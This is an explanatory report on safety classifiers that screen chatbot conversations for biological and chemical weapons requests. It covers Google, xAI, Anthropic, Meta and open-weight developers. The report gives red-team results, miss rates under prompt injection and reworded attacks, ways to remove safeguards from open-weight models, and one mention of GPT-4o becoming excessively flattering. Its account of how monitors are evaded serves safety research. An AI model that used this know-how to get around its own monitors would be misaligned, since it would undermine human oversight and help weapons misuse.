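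The report doesn't mention a separate output classifier for weapons, but it does set a standard for answers. Google considers an answer unacceptable if it gives concrete help with an attack, and acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. It also allows answers for education, research and defence. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between general explanations and practical help, and has published recall and precision for the models that apply this distinction. Google did not publish a miss rate, a false-positive rate or a count of successful attacks for Gemini 3 Pro.

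### How Google's threshold changed

Google eventually concluded that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, although it was the newer model and outscored Deep Think on a set of biology tests, most notably on questions about genetic cloning. The two models showed no statistically significant difference on a test of virology troubleshooting.

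This was partly because Google had changed the definition. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the first CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. A model could therefore make a person considerably more capable and still not reach the new level if that person would almost certainly fail anyway. Google said the new method was better calibrated to real-world harm.

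The new definition is defensible, and there was some evidence that Gemini 3 Pro offered little uplift. An outside evaluator found that the model could save time for technically trained users in chemistry and biology, but that it gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google's own experts reached similar conclusions. But Google did not publish a score for Gemini 3 Pro under the old method or for Deep Think under the new one, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the models and how much from the definition.

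Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked on biological tasks with or without help from language models. Unlike written tests, such a trial can measure practical skill. The trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google called the results a useful signal but did not report them.

The change had little visible effect on the safeguards, because Google kept protections against CBRN misuse on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. Google DeepMind (2025) had written in September that its standard approach included applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. An alert may have prompted the additional safeguards in August, but by November Google no longer relied on one to justify keeping them.

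### xAI's filters for Grok 4

xAI had considered classifiers before it released a model with them. In February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework Draft* (2025) listed filters on inputs and outputs among the safeguards that it might use against weapons of mass destruction. The company said that it would choose its tests and thresholds later.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, said that AI-based input filters rejected requests about biological and chemical weapons in the company's consumer products and API. It is unclear whether the filters were already running in July.

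xAI justified the filters by what Grok 4 could do. With its safeguards removed, the API version answered 60% of the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, and the web version answered 71%. Human experts scored 22.1%. Both versions also beat the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and said that it had added the filters because of the model's strong abilities in biology and chemistry.

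In its framework, xAI (2025) identified five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods. It developed the list with specialists at organisations including SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. xAI's filters look for content about these steps and return a short refusal. The company can make exceptions for vetted users and for information that anyone could easily find online. xAI did not say that Grok 4 had crossed a capability threshold, and the framework set none for biology or chemistry.

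The framework describes the filters as classifiers that check "user inputs or model outputs", which partly answers Stein-Perlman's criticism that xAI had not explained what its filters were. But the model card has a section on input filters and none on output filters, and the filter xAI later tested separately was also for inputs. The evidence that Grok had an output classifier against weapons in 2025 is therefore weak. Without one, only the model's own refusals could stop a request that got past the input filter.

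xAI did not apply the filters to nuclear or radiological weapons. It considered these risks acceptable because governments restrict both the information and the materials, and it relied on refusals for them instead.

### A limit on answers

xAI's rule for release concerns how often a model answers dangerous questions. The company wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry with SecureBio, and a model may be released only if it answers fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. The rule applies however capable the model is. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, a capability assessment determines whether the strongest safeguards are necessary.

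An advantage of this approach is that xAI can apply the safeguards without first deciding whether a model is dangerous, which can be very hard, as the cases of Opus 4 and Deep Think show. The drawback is that the same limit applies to weak and strong models, even though wrongly answering a harmful question matters more if the answer is expert advice.

The limit is also fairly loose for a project that requires many answers. If one in 20 restricted questions got through, someone who asked 30 would on average get one or two answered at the first attempt. That is not much help by itself, but they could rephrase the blocked questions. The framework does not require the test questions to include jailbreaks or the testers to keep trying, so a model could meet the limit and still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

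xAI (2025) kept both the limit and the filters when it revised the framework in December. The revised document states that it complies with California's law on frontier AI, which took effect after xAI had already adopted the filters.

### Miss rates for the Grok 4.1 filter

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for the input filter alone, without the model's refusals. xAI had built what it called a new and more robust filter for this model, which it released in November. It trained the filter on a mixture of synthetic examples and real traffic, and used Grok to disguise some of the examples with known attacks.

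The company tested the filter on single messages that asked for restricted information. It then repeated the test with prompt injection, in which the message contains text meant to override the system's instructions.

| Subject | Direct requests missed | Requests missed with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

xAI's filter was good at recognising direct requests but much worse at recognising disguised ones. It missed one in five biology requests that used prompt injection, nearly seven times the rate for direct requests. xAI said, accurately, that almost all direct requests were refused, and that it wanted to make the filter more robust.

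xAI did not say how many requests were in the test. If there were 100 about chemistry, for example, a result with no misses would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Nor did it publish a false-positive rate, so the results do not show whether biologists could still use Grok for ordinary work.

The model can still refuse a request that the filter misses. In a separate test covering many kinds of harmful request, Grok 4.1 answered between 5% and 7% of the requests, depending on the version. If the filter missed 3% of direct requests, the model answered 7%, and the two failed independently, about 0.2% of direct requests would get through both.

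That estimate is probably too favourable for biology. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intention to break the law, but not to refuse questions merely because they are sensitive. A technical question about a virus, asked without a reason, might not show any such intention. In that case the filter may be the only real barrier, and the miss rate for the whole system could be close to the filter's own 3% or 20%. A rate of 20% would be four times xAI's limit for release.

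The card also corrects an earlier result for Grok 4. xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in tests said to cover six languages. It later discovered that it had tested only the English requests. Stein-Perlman had already called the company's claims about refusals dubious. The mistake does not affect the filter results for Grok 4.1, but it is a reason to want outside checks on figures that a company produces from its private test sets.

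### Grok after 2025

In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) again stated that the input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge. When xAI (2026) revised its framework again in June, it still listed classifiers as a safeguard, now for CBRN topics in general, but no longer specified whether they checked inputs or outputs. It also described a broader release decision, in which it weighs the probability and scale of harm, the strength of the safeguards and a margin for error.

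xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, reports how often the complete system refused dangerous questions. (By then the company also traded as SpaceXAI.) The system refused 97.9% of those about biology and 96.7% of those about chemistry. Both results would meet the earlier limit of one answer in 20. They include the model's training and its standing instructions as well as the filters, so they can't show how much the filters contributed.

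The results are also hard to compare with those for Grok 4.1. The complete Grok 4.5 system missed 3.3% of the chemistry questions, while the Grok 4.1 filter alone had missed 0% of direct requests. Adding safeguards to a filter should not make it miss more of the same questions, so either the test changed or the filter became weaker on chemistry. A harder test seems quite possible, because xAI used a different set of questions with both handwritten and synthetic examples.

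That set included harmless questions, but xAI published results only for the dangerous ones. The company says that its safeguards are precise and that it does not restrict legitimate uses. It has the data to support this claim for biology and chemistry, and a false-positive rate would be more useful to researchers than the assurance.

xAI called Grok 4.5's knowledge of dual-use biology and chemistry "sub-threshold", but did not give the threshold. The model scored 65.5% on the virology test, between the two scores that had led xAI to name biology as its highest concern a year earlier. The tests may have differed, since the earlier one left out questions with images. Still, xAI kept its filters on a model that it considered below its threshold, so it clearly did not treat a crossing as a condition for using them.

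LatchBio, a biology software company, tested the next model, Grok 4.6, with routine research tasks and disguised requests for dangerous biological work. It found that the refusals came mainly from the model's own reasoning, and that input classifiers played a smaller part than in other models it had assessed. This fits the results for Grok 4.1, whose filter missed disguised requests much more often than direct ones.

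According to xAI, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio combines these rates in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. xAI says that Grok 4.6 was the only model to exceed 50% on both. It still did not refuse about 41% of the dangerous tasks.

### Meta's optional tools and hosted models

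Meta offered Llama Guard, a classifier that could recognise requests about biological and chemical weapons, before any other large developer deployed one for that purpose. But Llama Guard was optional, so a person who wanted help with a weapon could run a Llama model without it.

Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, is different because users reach it through a service that Meta runs. A classifier like Llama Guard could become a real barrier there, since users would no longer control it.

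Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework defines its weapons thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out an attack that could be catastrophic. It considers governments and private groups, both skilled and unskilled, which is a wider range of attackers than in Anthropic's CBRN-3 or OpenAI's High capability thresholds. Those concentrate on people with limited expertise.

Meta's strictest measures apply if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. A model that would otherwise be too dangerous might therefore be acceptable with strong enough safeguards. As at Anthropic and OpenAI, the threshold does not by itself require a classifier.

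One outside comparison suggests that Muse Spark was relatively unrestricted on harmless questions. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) tested four chatbots on 73 harmless science and technology questions of the kind a novice might ask. On the quantitative questions, Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro scored very high. ChatGPT 5.2 was only partly useful, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sparsest answers and apparently refused some questions by mistake.

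This ordering is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic and OpenAI had the most restrictive safeguards, and it illustrates how those safeguards may make chatbots less helpful to ordinary users. But it is weak evidence about classifiers, because some models simply write shorter answers than others, and a test of harmless questions does not measure how well a chatbot resists dangerous ones.

### Differences in protection

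These differences matter because strong classifiers on one model may only lead an attacker to use another, equally capable model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. It is hard to judge whether they have done so when a developer publishes no test results.

AISI, the British institute that tested OpenAI's safeguards, reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it examined, and that some models' safeguards were more effective than others'.

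The table below compares the first classifiers or related protections each company reported. Meta's entry is Llama Guard, which was available to operators long before Muse Spark.

| | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 for unspecified interventions, November 2025 for input filters | August 2025 | December 2023 |
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, then Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4 | Llama Guard, an optional tool |
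| Scope | CBRN weapons; input filters mentioned, output classifier not specified | Biological and chemical weapons; input filters, with output filters also listed in the framework | Weapons in general; inputs or outputs, as the operator chooses |
| Stated trigger | Early-warning level reached and critical level not ruled out; precaution for Gemini 3 Pro | Strong ability in biology and chemistry, with no declared crossing of a threshold | None; the operator decides |
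| Published evidence | No test figures for the safeguards on either model | For Grok 4.1's filter, 3% of direct biology requests missed and 0% of chemistry requests, rising to 20% and 12% with prompt injection; no false-positive rate | Scores of 0.798 on prompts and 0.716 on answers for all weapons together, where 1 is perfect |

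## How classifiers became cheaper to run

The classifiers Anthropic tested in early 2025 added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce an answer. In January 2026 the company announced a system that it expected to add about 1%. Most of the reduction came from giving every conversation a check that takes very little computation and sending only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Google DeepMind published a similar design for Gemini in the same month, but tested it on cyberattacks and not on biological or chemical weapons.

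### Where the cost comes from

A classifier built from a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it checks, so the cost it adds depends mainly on its size relative to the chatbot. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised computing costs by about 25%. A classifier as capable as the chatbot could double them, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). If the classifier also writes out its reasons, the developer pays for those tokens too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore calculates cost using separate prices for tokens read and tokens written, and notes that prices differ about tenfold between small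 and large models.

Classifiers can also slow the chatbot down. A small input classifier can run while the chatbot reads the prompt, so it doesn't have to delay the reply. An output classifier can check a token only after the chatbot has produced it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports delays of 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, running on a single graphics card. A probe that reused the chatbot's calculations took about 4 milliseconds.

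A smaller classifier would save money and time, but Sharma and colleagues had found that smaller classifiers blocked more harmless chemistry questions. A developer who simply shrinks the classifier therefore saves money while leaving more users without answers to harmless questions.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

Anthropic's next design was at first more expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers had learned to exploit a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. An answer can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the prompt that produced it. The red-teamers' attacks also made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack, but only to 49% under another. The researchers worried that later attacks would do less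 damage to the answers.

A single exchange classifier replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It scored the prompt first, then kept scoring the conversation as the chatbot wrote its answer. The existing input classifier could do this without special training. The new system cost about 50% more to run than the old one, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

The researchers compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer on more than five of eight CBRN questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate.

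### A cheap first stage

A cascade reduces the cost by using a cheap classifier to decide which conversations need an expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share f of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f · c₂

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much computing as the chatbot and sends 5% of traffic to a second stage, which would use 25% if it ran on all traffic. The total is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%, about one-eleventh of that 25%. Sending on 10% of traffic would raise the total only to 3.5%. As in OpenAI's two-tier system, a false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check.

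Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in 2025 that an attacker may only have to fool the weaker model. In the 2026 system, Anthropic set the first stage's cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming.

Anthropic fine-tuned the second stage of its first cascade from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a model that needed about a third as much computing for the first stage. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so it used about 0.3 times as much computing in total as the first stage, which accounted for 77% of the cascade's computing.

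This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, which had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute by a factor of three. Adding the first stage cut the total by a further factor of about 1.8. The first stage now accounted for most of the remaining compute, so the researchers needed to replace its small language model with something that used much less.

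### What a linear probe computes

Each layer of a chatbot turns a token into a list of numbers, called activations, that the chatbot uses to choose its next word. A linear probe converts these numbers into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns from labelled examples. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds b, a learned constant, and the sigmoid function σ turns the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82.

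The chatbot already computes the activations, so the probe adds only its own multiplications and additions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrated this with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

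The 2025 experiments had already suggested that probes could detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. The better probes did this about as well as classifiers that cost 2% to 9% as much to run as the chatbot. Another method, retraining only the chatbot's final layer as a classifier, did slightly better than a separate model that cost 25% as much to run as the chatbot. But the test attacks came from people attacking other systems, and nobody had yet tried to defeat these detectors directly.

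Training a probe to monitor an answer in progress is harder. The loss function for the 2025 output classifier treated an innocent opening as harmful if the answer later became harmful, but the new method gives such openings very little weight. If z_t is the probe's total (w · h + b) averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the loss is

L = Σ_t a_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z_t)), with a_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

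L_BCE is again the binary cross-entropy, and y is 1 for a harmful conversation. A token with a score of 4 receives about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −2. The loss therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. This suits a system that stops the answer at the first alarm. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

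The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it used every layer, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and did worse with fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Combining two language-model classifiers helped less because their mistakes were more similar.

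### Anthropic's production system

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. OpenAI's cascade instead starts by checking whether the content concerns biology.

Anthropic ran the system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live conversations without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for further checking, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

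| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

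Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the production system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any design in the table. The reduction is about eightfold against the earlier cascade and about 29-fold against the previous generation. The paper also mentions a 100-fold reduction, but that figure comes from an experiment on recorded attacks rather than live traffic, and it compares a cascade with running the small classifier on every exchange.

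Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives 1% as the approximate overhead if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is plausible, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead would be about 0.8%, although the previous-generation system in the table was not identical to the one from early 2025. Anthropic gave no percentage for Sonnet 4.5, the model it tested. The same Haiku classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper chatbot.

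The production system cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% of live traffic under the previous generation to about 0.05%. Anthropic's announcement suggested a larger improvement because it reported an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% from early 2025. The production system refused slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.05% would mean about 5,000 blocks instead of 40,000. If 95 of those 5,000 were correct, precision would still be only 1.9%.

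Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, just over a third of the central estimate for the 2025 invited test. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Anthropic concluded that no one had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. As with the invited test, the result is less clear under a looser standard, because the attack using this vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions.

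Finding only one high-risk vulnerability also doesn't establish that the new system is more robust. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if the attempts were independent. At the earlier cascade's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so the data hardly distinguish the two cascades. Anthropic had also changed the test before evaluating the cascades, replacing four of the questions and paying less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The results are fairly good evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the cost of running its classifiers without an obvious loss of protection.

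### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse. Their probes used activations from one layer in the middle of the model and checked only the prompt. The simplest one scored each token and averaged the scores over all n tokens:

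f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

where x_j is the list of activations for token j. The system flags a prompt if σ(f + b) exceeds a cut-off.

Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts because the harmless text outweighs the harmful part. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt. Google's long test prompts, which contained large amounts of computer code, were about this length.

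Using the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but a mistaken high score on any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a very long harmless prompt can then flag the whole prompt. The researchers preferred a compromise that averages the scores within each run of ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe has learned are informative, and then uses the highest of these averages.

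| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. Google avoided most of this expense by redesigning the probe. An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced another probe that performed about as well.

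In Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe decides clear cases in both directions. It passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them using written instructions. In the researchers' tests, this cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt and made slightly fewer errors, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

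The preferred probe cost over 10,000 times less than Flash on its own. In the main results, Flash had a lower overall error than the probe (2.04% versus 2.64%), although one summary in the paper describes the new probes as better than language models. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

Both methods missed many attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. The probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

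All of Google's published results come from offline test sets, and its paper reports no red-teaming hours or refusal rate on live traffic. The closest figure to a refusal rate is the 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts that its preferred probe flagged. This can't be fairly compared with the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's system refused, because the subjects and test material are too different. Google said the findings had informed probes that it now uses against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The paper does not show that Google uses them against biological or chemical weapons.

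### Later work in 2026

Researchers have since tried to make probes more accurate while keeping the cost of running them just as low. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* had tested adding a short instruction after the prompt, asking the model whether the request was harmful, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that a 29-token addition of this kind consistently improved the detection of malicious prompts, including on test sets the probe was not trained on.

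Low running costs also make it practical to use many monitors at once, such as one for each kind of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a compact design that its developers tested with 1,000 probes running together. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, Anthropic also uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier to guard Claude Opus 5 against cyber misuse.

Making a classifier cheaper to run does not by itself reduce false positives. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) argues that earlier classifiers, including Anthropic's, did not address shortcut learning, in which a classifier reacts to superficial signs of harm instead of what the user is asking for. Some false positives are also deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5's classifier at launch blocked some requests that were very likely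 harmless, to leave a margin of safety.

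## Open-weight models, where developers cannot enforce a classifier

A developer can enforce a classifier only on a service it controls, however little the classifier costs to run. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented computers, and decide whether a classifier checks its inputs and outputs.

### Who decides whether the classifier runs

A person running a downloaded model chooses all the software around it, including whether to run a classifier, which the user of a hosted service cannot do. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. A linear probe has the same weakness, because the operator can leave out the extra calculation it requires.

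Developers also lose the monitoring and user bans that support a classifier. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that these safeguards, like classifiers, require control over access to the model. Flaws are also difficult to fix after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, because existing copies would keep working, and the larger version has over 3 million downloads a month.

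Some people use open-weight models through cloud companies, which can add a classifier. Classifiers vary widely in how well they work. In tests reported in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Google's general-purpose ShieldGemma caught only 50.9% of dangerous biology prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 84.5% but blocked 11.3% of harmless prompts. A much smaller classifier, built on a model trained on biomedical text, caught 98.9% and blocked 0.3% of harmless ones. It caught only 80% of dangerous prompts when the researchers reworded them, so the 98.9% figure is a poor guide to how it would handle deliberate attacks.

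### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a month after it first treated a product as High capability in biology. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests but assumed an attacker could undo this training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how capable gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity if a skilled attacker modified it to do harm. They assumed the attacker could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

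Wallace and colleagues compared their modified versions of gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. On most of these tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance it.

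OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before outside users get a model rated High, and gpt-oss appeared to be below that level even in its most dangerous form. OpenAI could therefore release it without an enforceable classifier. Because OpenAI could do little after the release, it also gave more weight than usual to how much the model would add to what attackers already had.

Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which makes their conclusion that the added risk was small more convincing. The modified gpt-oss's margin below OpenAI's High threshold is less reassuring. In tests by SecureBio, it and GPT-5's main reasoning model both performed about as well on average as o3, yet OpenAI treated the GPT-5 model as High that same month. OpenAI might have had other reasons for caution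 about GPT-5, such as its general ability, but the biology scores alone do not explain why GPT-5 needed monitors and gpt-oss did not.

Comparing each new model with existing ones could also let open-weight models pass the threshold gradually. Each release looks acceptable if it adds only a little to the best open-weight model, but the additions accumulate across developers.

Open-weight models have improved since then. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in 2026 that her team had found open-weight models roughly comparable to frontier models and their safeguards cheap to remove. But she said that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. Few developers seem to have tested for these risks. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of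 open-weight models released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none.

### Removing hazardous material from training data

The main alternative to a classifier is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place, and an attacker can reverse the training to get at it. If the model was never trained on the dangerous material, the attacker has to do that training themselves.

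*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the filtering of training data by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The filter resembled the cascades that guard chatbots, but it checked training documents instead of conversations. A keyword check cleared every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was over 90% of them. A small classifier could then examine the rest and keep the harmless ones.

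For the main phase of training, the researchers used only the keyword list and removed 8.4% of the documents. They used the classifier only in the final phase, and only for some models. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of biology knowledge related to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless data quickly undid the main rival technique but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

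These results are impressive, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far less computing than the million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's study could afford. The models were also small. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters, and a larger model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work.

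Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers noted that a person who can find the passage may not need the model, though a novice might still want help understanding it. The rival technique made the models worse at using such passages, so the two safeguards complemented each other. No combination withstood every attack, however.

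OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering the training data for gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the data from several biology collections, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on the full amount. This is weak evidence against more thorough removal, because the same facts often appear in many documents, and halving a collection may leave most of them in place.

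Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, concluded in 2026 that the effect of filtering training data depends on how developers do it. The effect seems to last when they remove material on a whole field of science, but filtering seems to work less well for niche topics or for general behaviour such as toxicity. Developers therefore face a difficult choice in biology, because removing a whole field would also make the model less useful to legitimate scientists. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes one compromise, in which developers leave the most dual-use abilities out of widely available models and offer them separately to accredited researchers.

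A more pessimistic essay, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that better AI agents will do much of the engineering needed to defeat these safeguards. If so, someone who lacks the expertise to remove a safeguard today may later be able to pay for AI agents to do it.

### What open-weight developers say about their own services

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral also offer their models as hosted services, where they could enforce classifiers as Anthropic and OpenAI do. There is little public evidence that any of them runs a classifier designed to detect biological or chemical weapons misuse. They may do so without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot rely on a safeguard that a company has not described or let anyone test.

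Mistral has at least released a suitable kind of tool, an open-weight classifier called Shieldstral. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that it checks text and images against rules written in plain language. The release does not show that Mistral runs Shieldstral on its own service, or that the classifier recognises dangerous biology.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, its June 2026 model, and did not answer a news outlet's questions about it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would delay releasing the weights of its next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai was responding to the model's hacking ability, not to biological risk.

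Outside tests have found weak protection in open-weight models. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

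CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on. Its comparison is therefore a fair measure of what someone can get from the downloaded weights. It does not show whether Z.ai or DeepSeek blocks the same questions on its own service. CAISI warned that tests of those services might give different results.

The pattern extends beyond Chinese models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models from ten major developers. Refusal rates on dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the top of that range.

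### Whether open-weight models make other classifiers pointless

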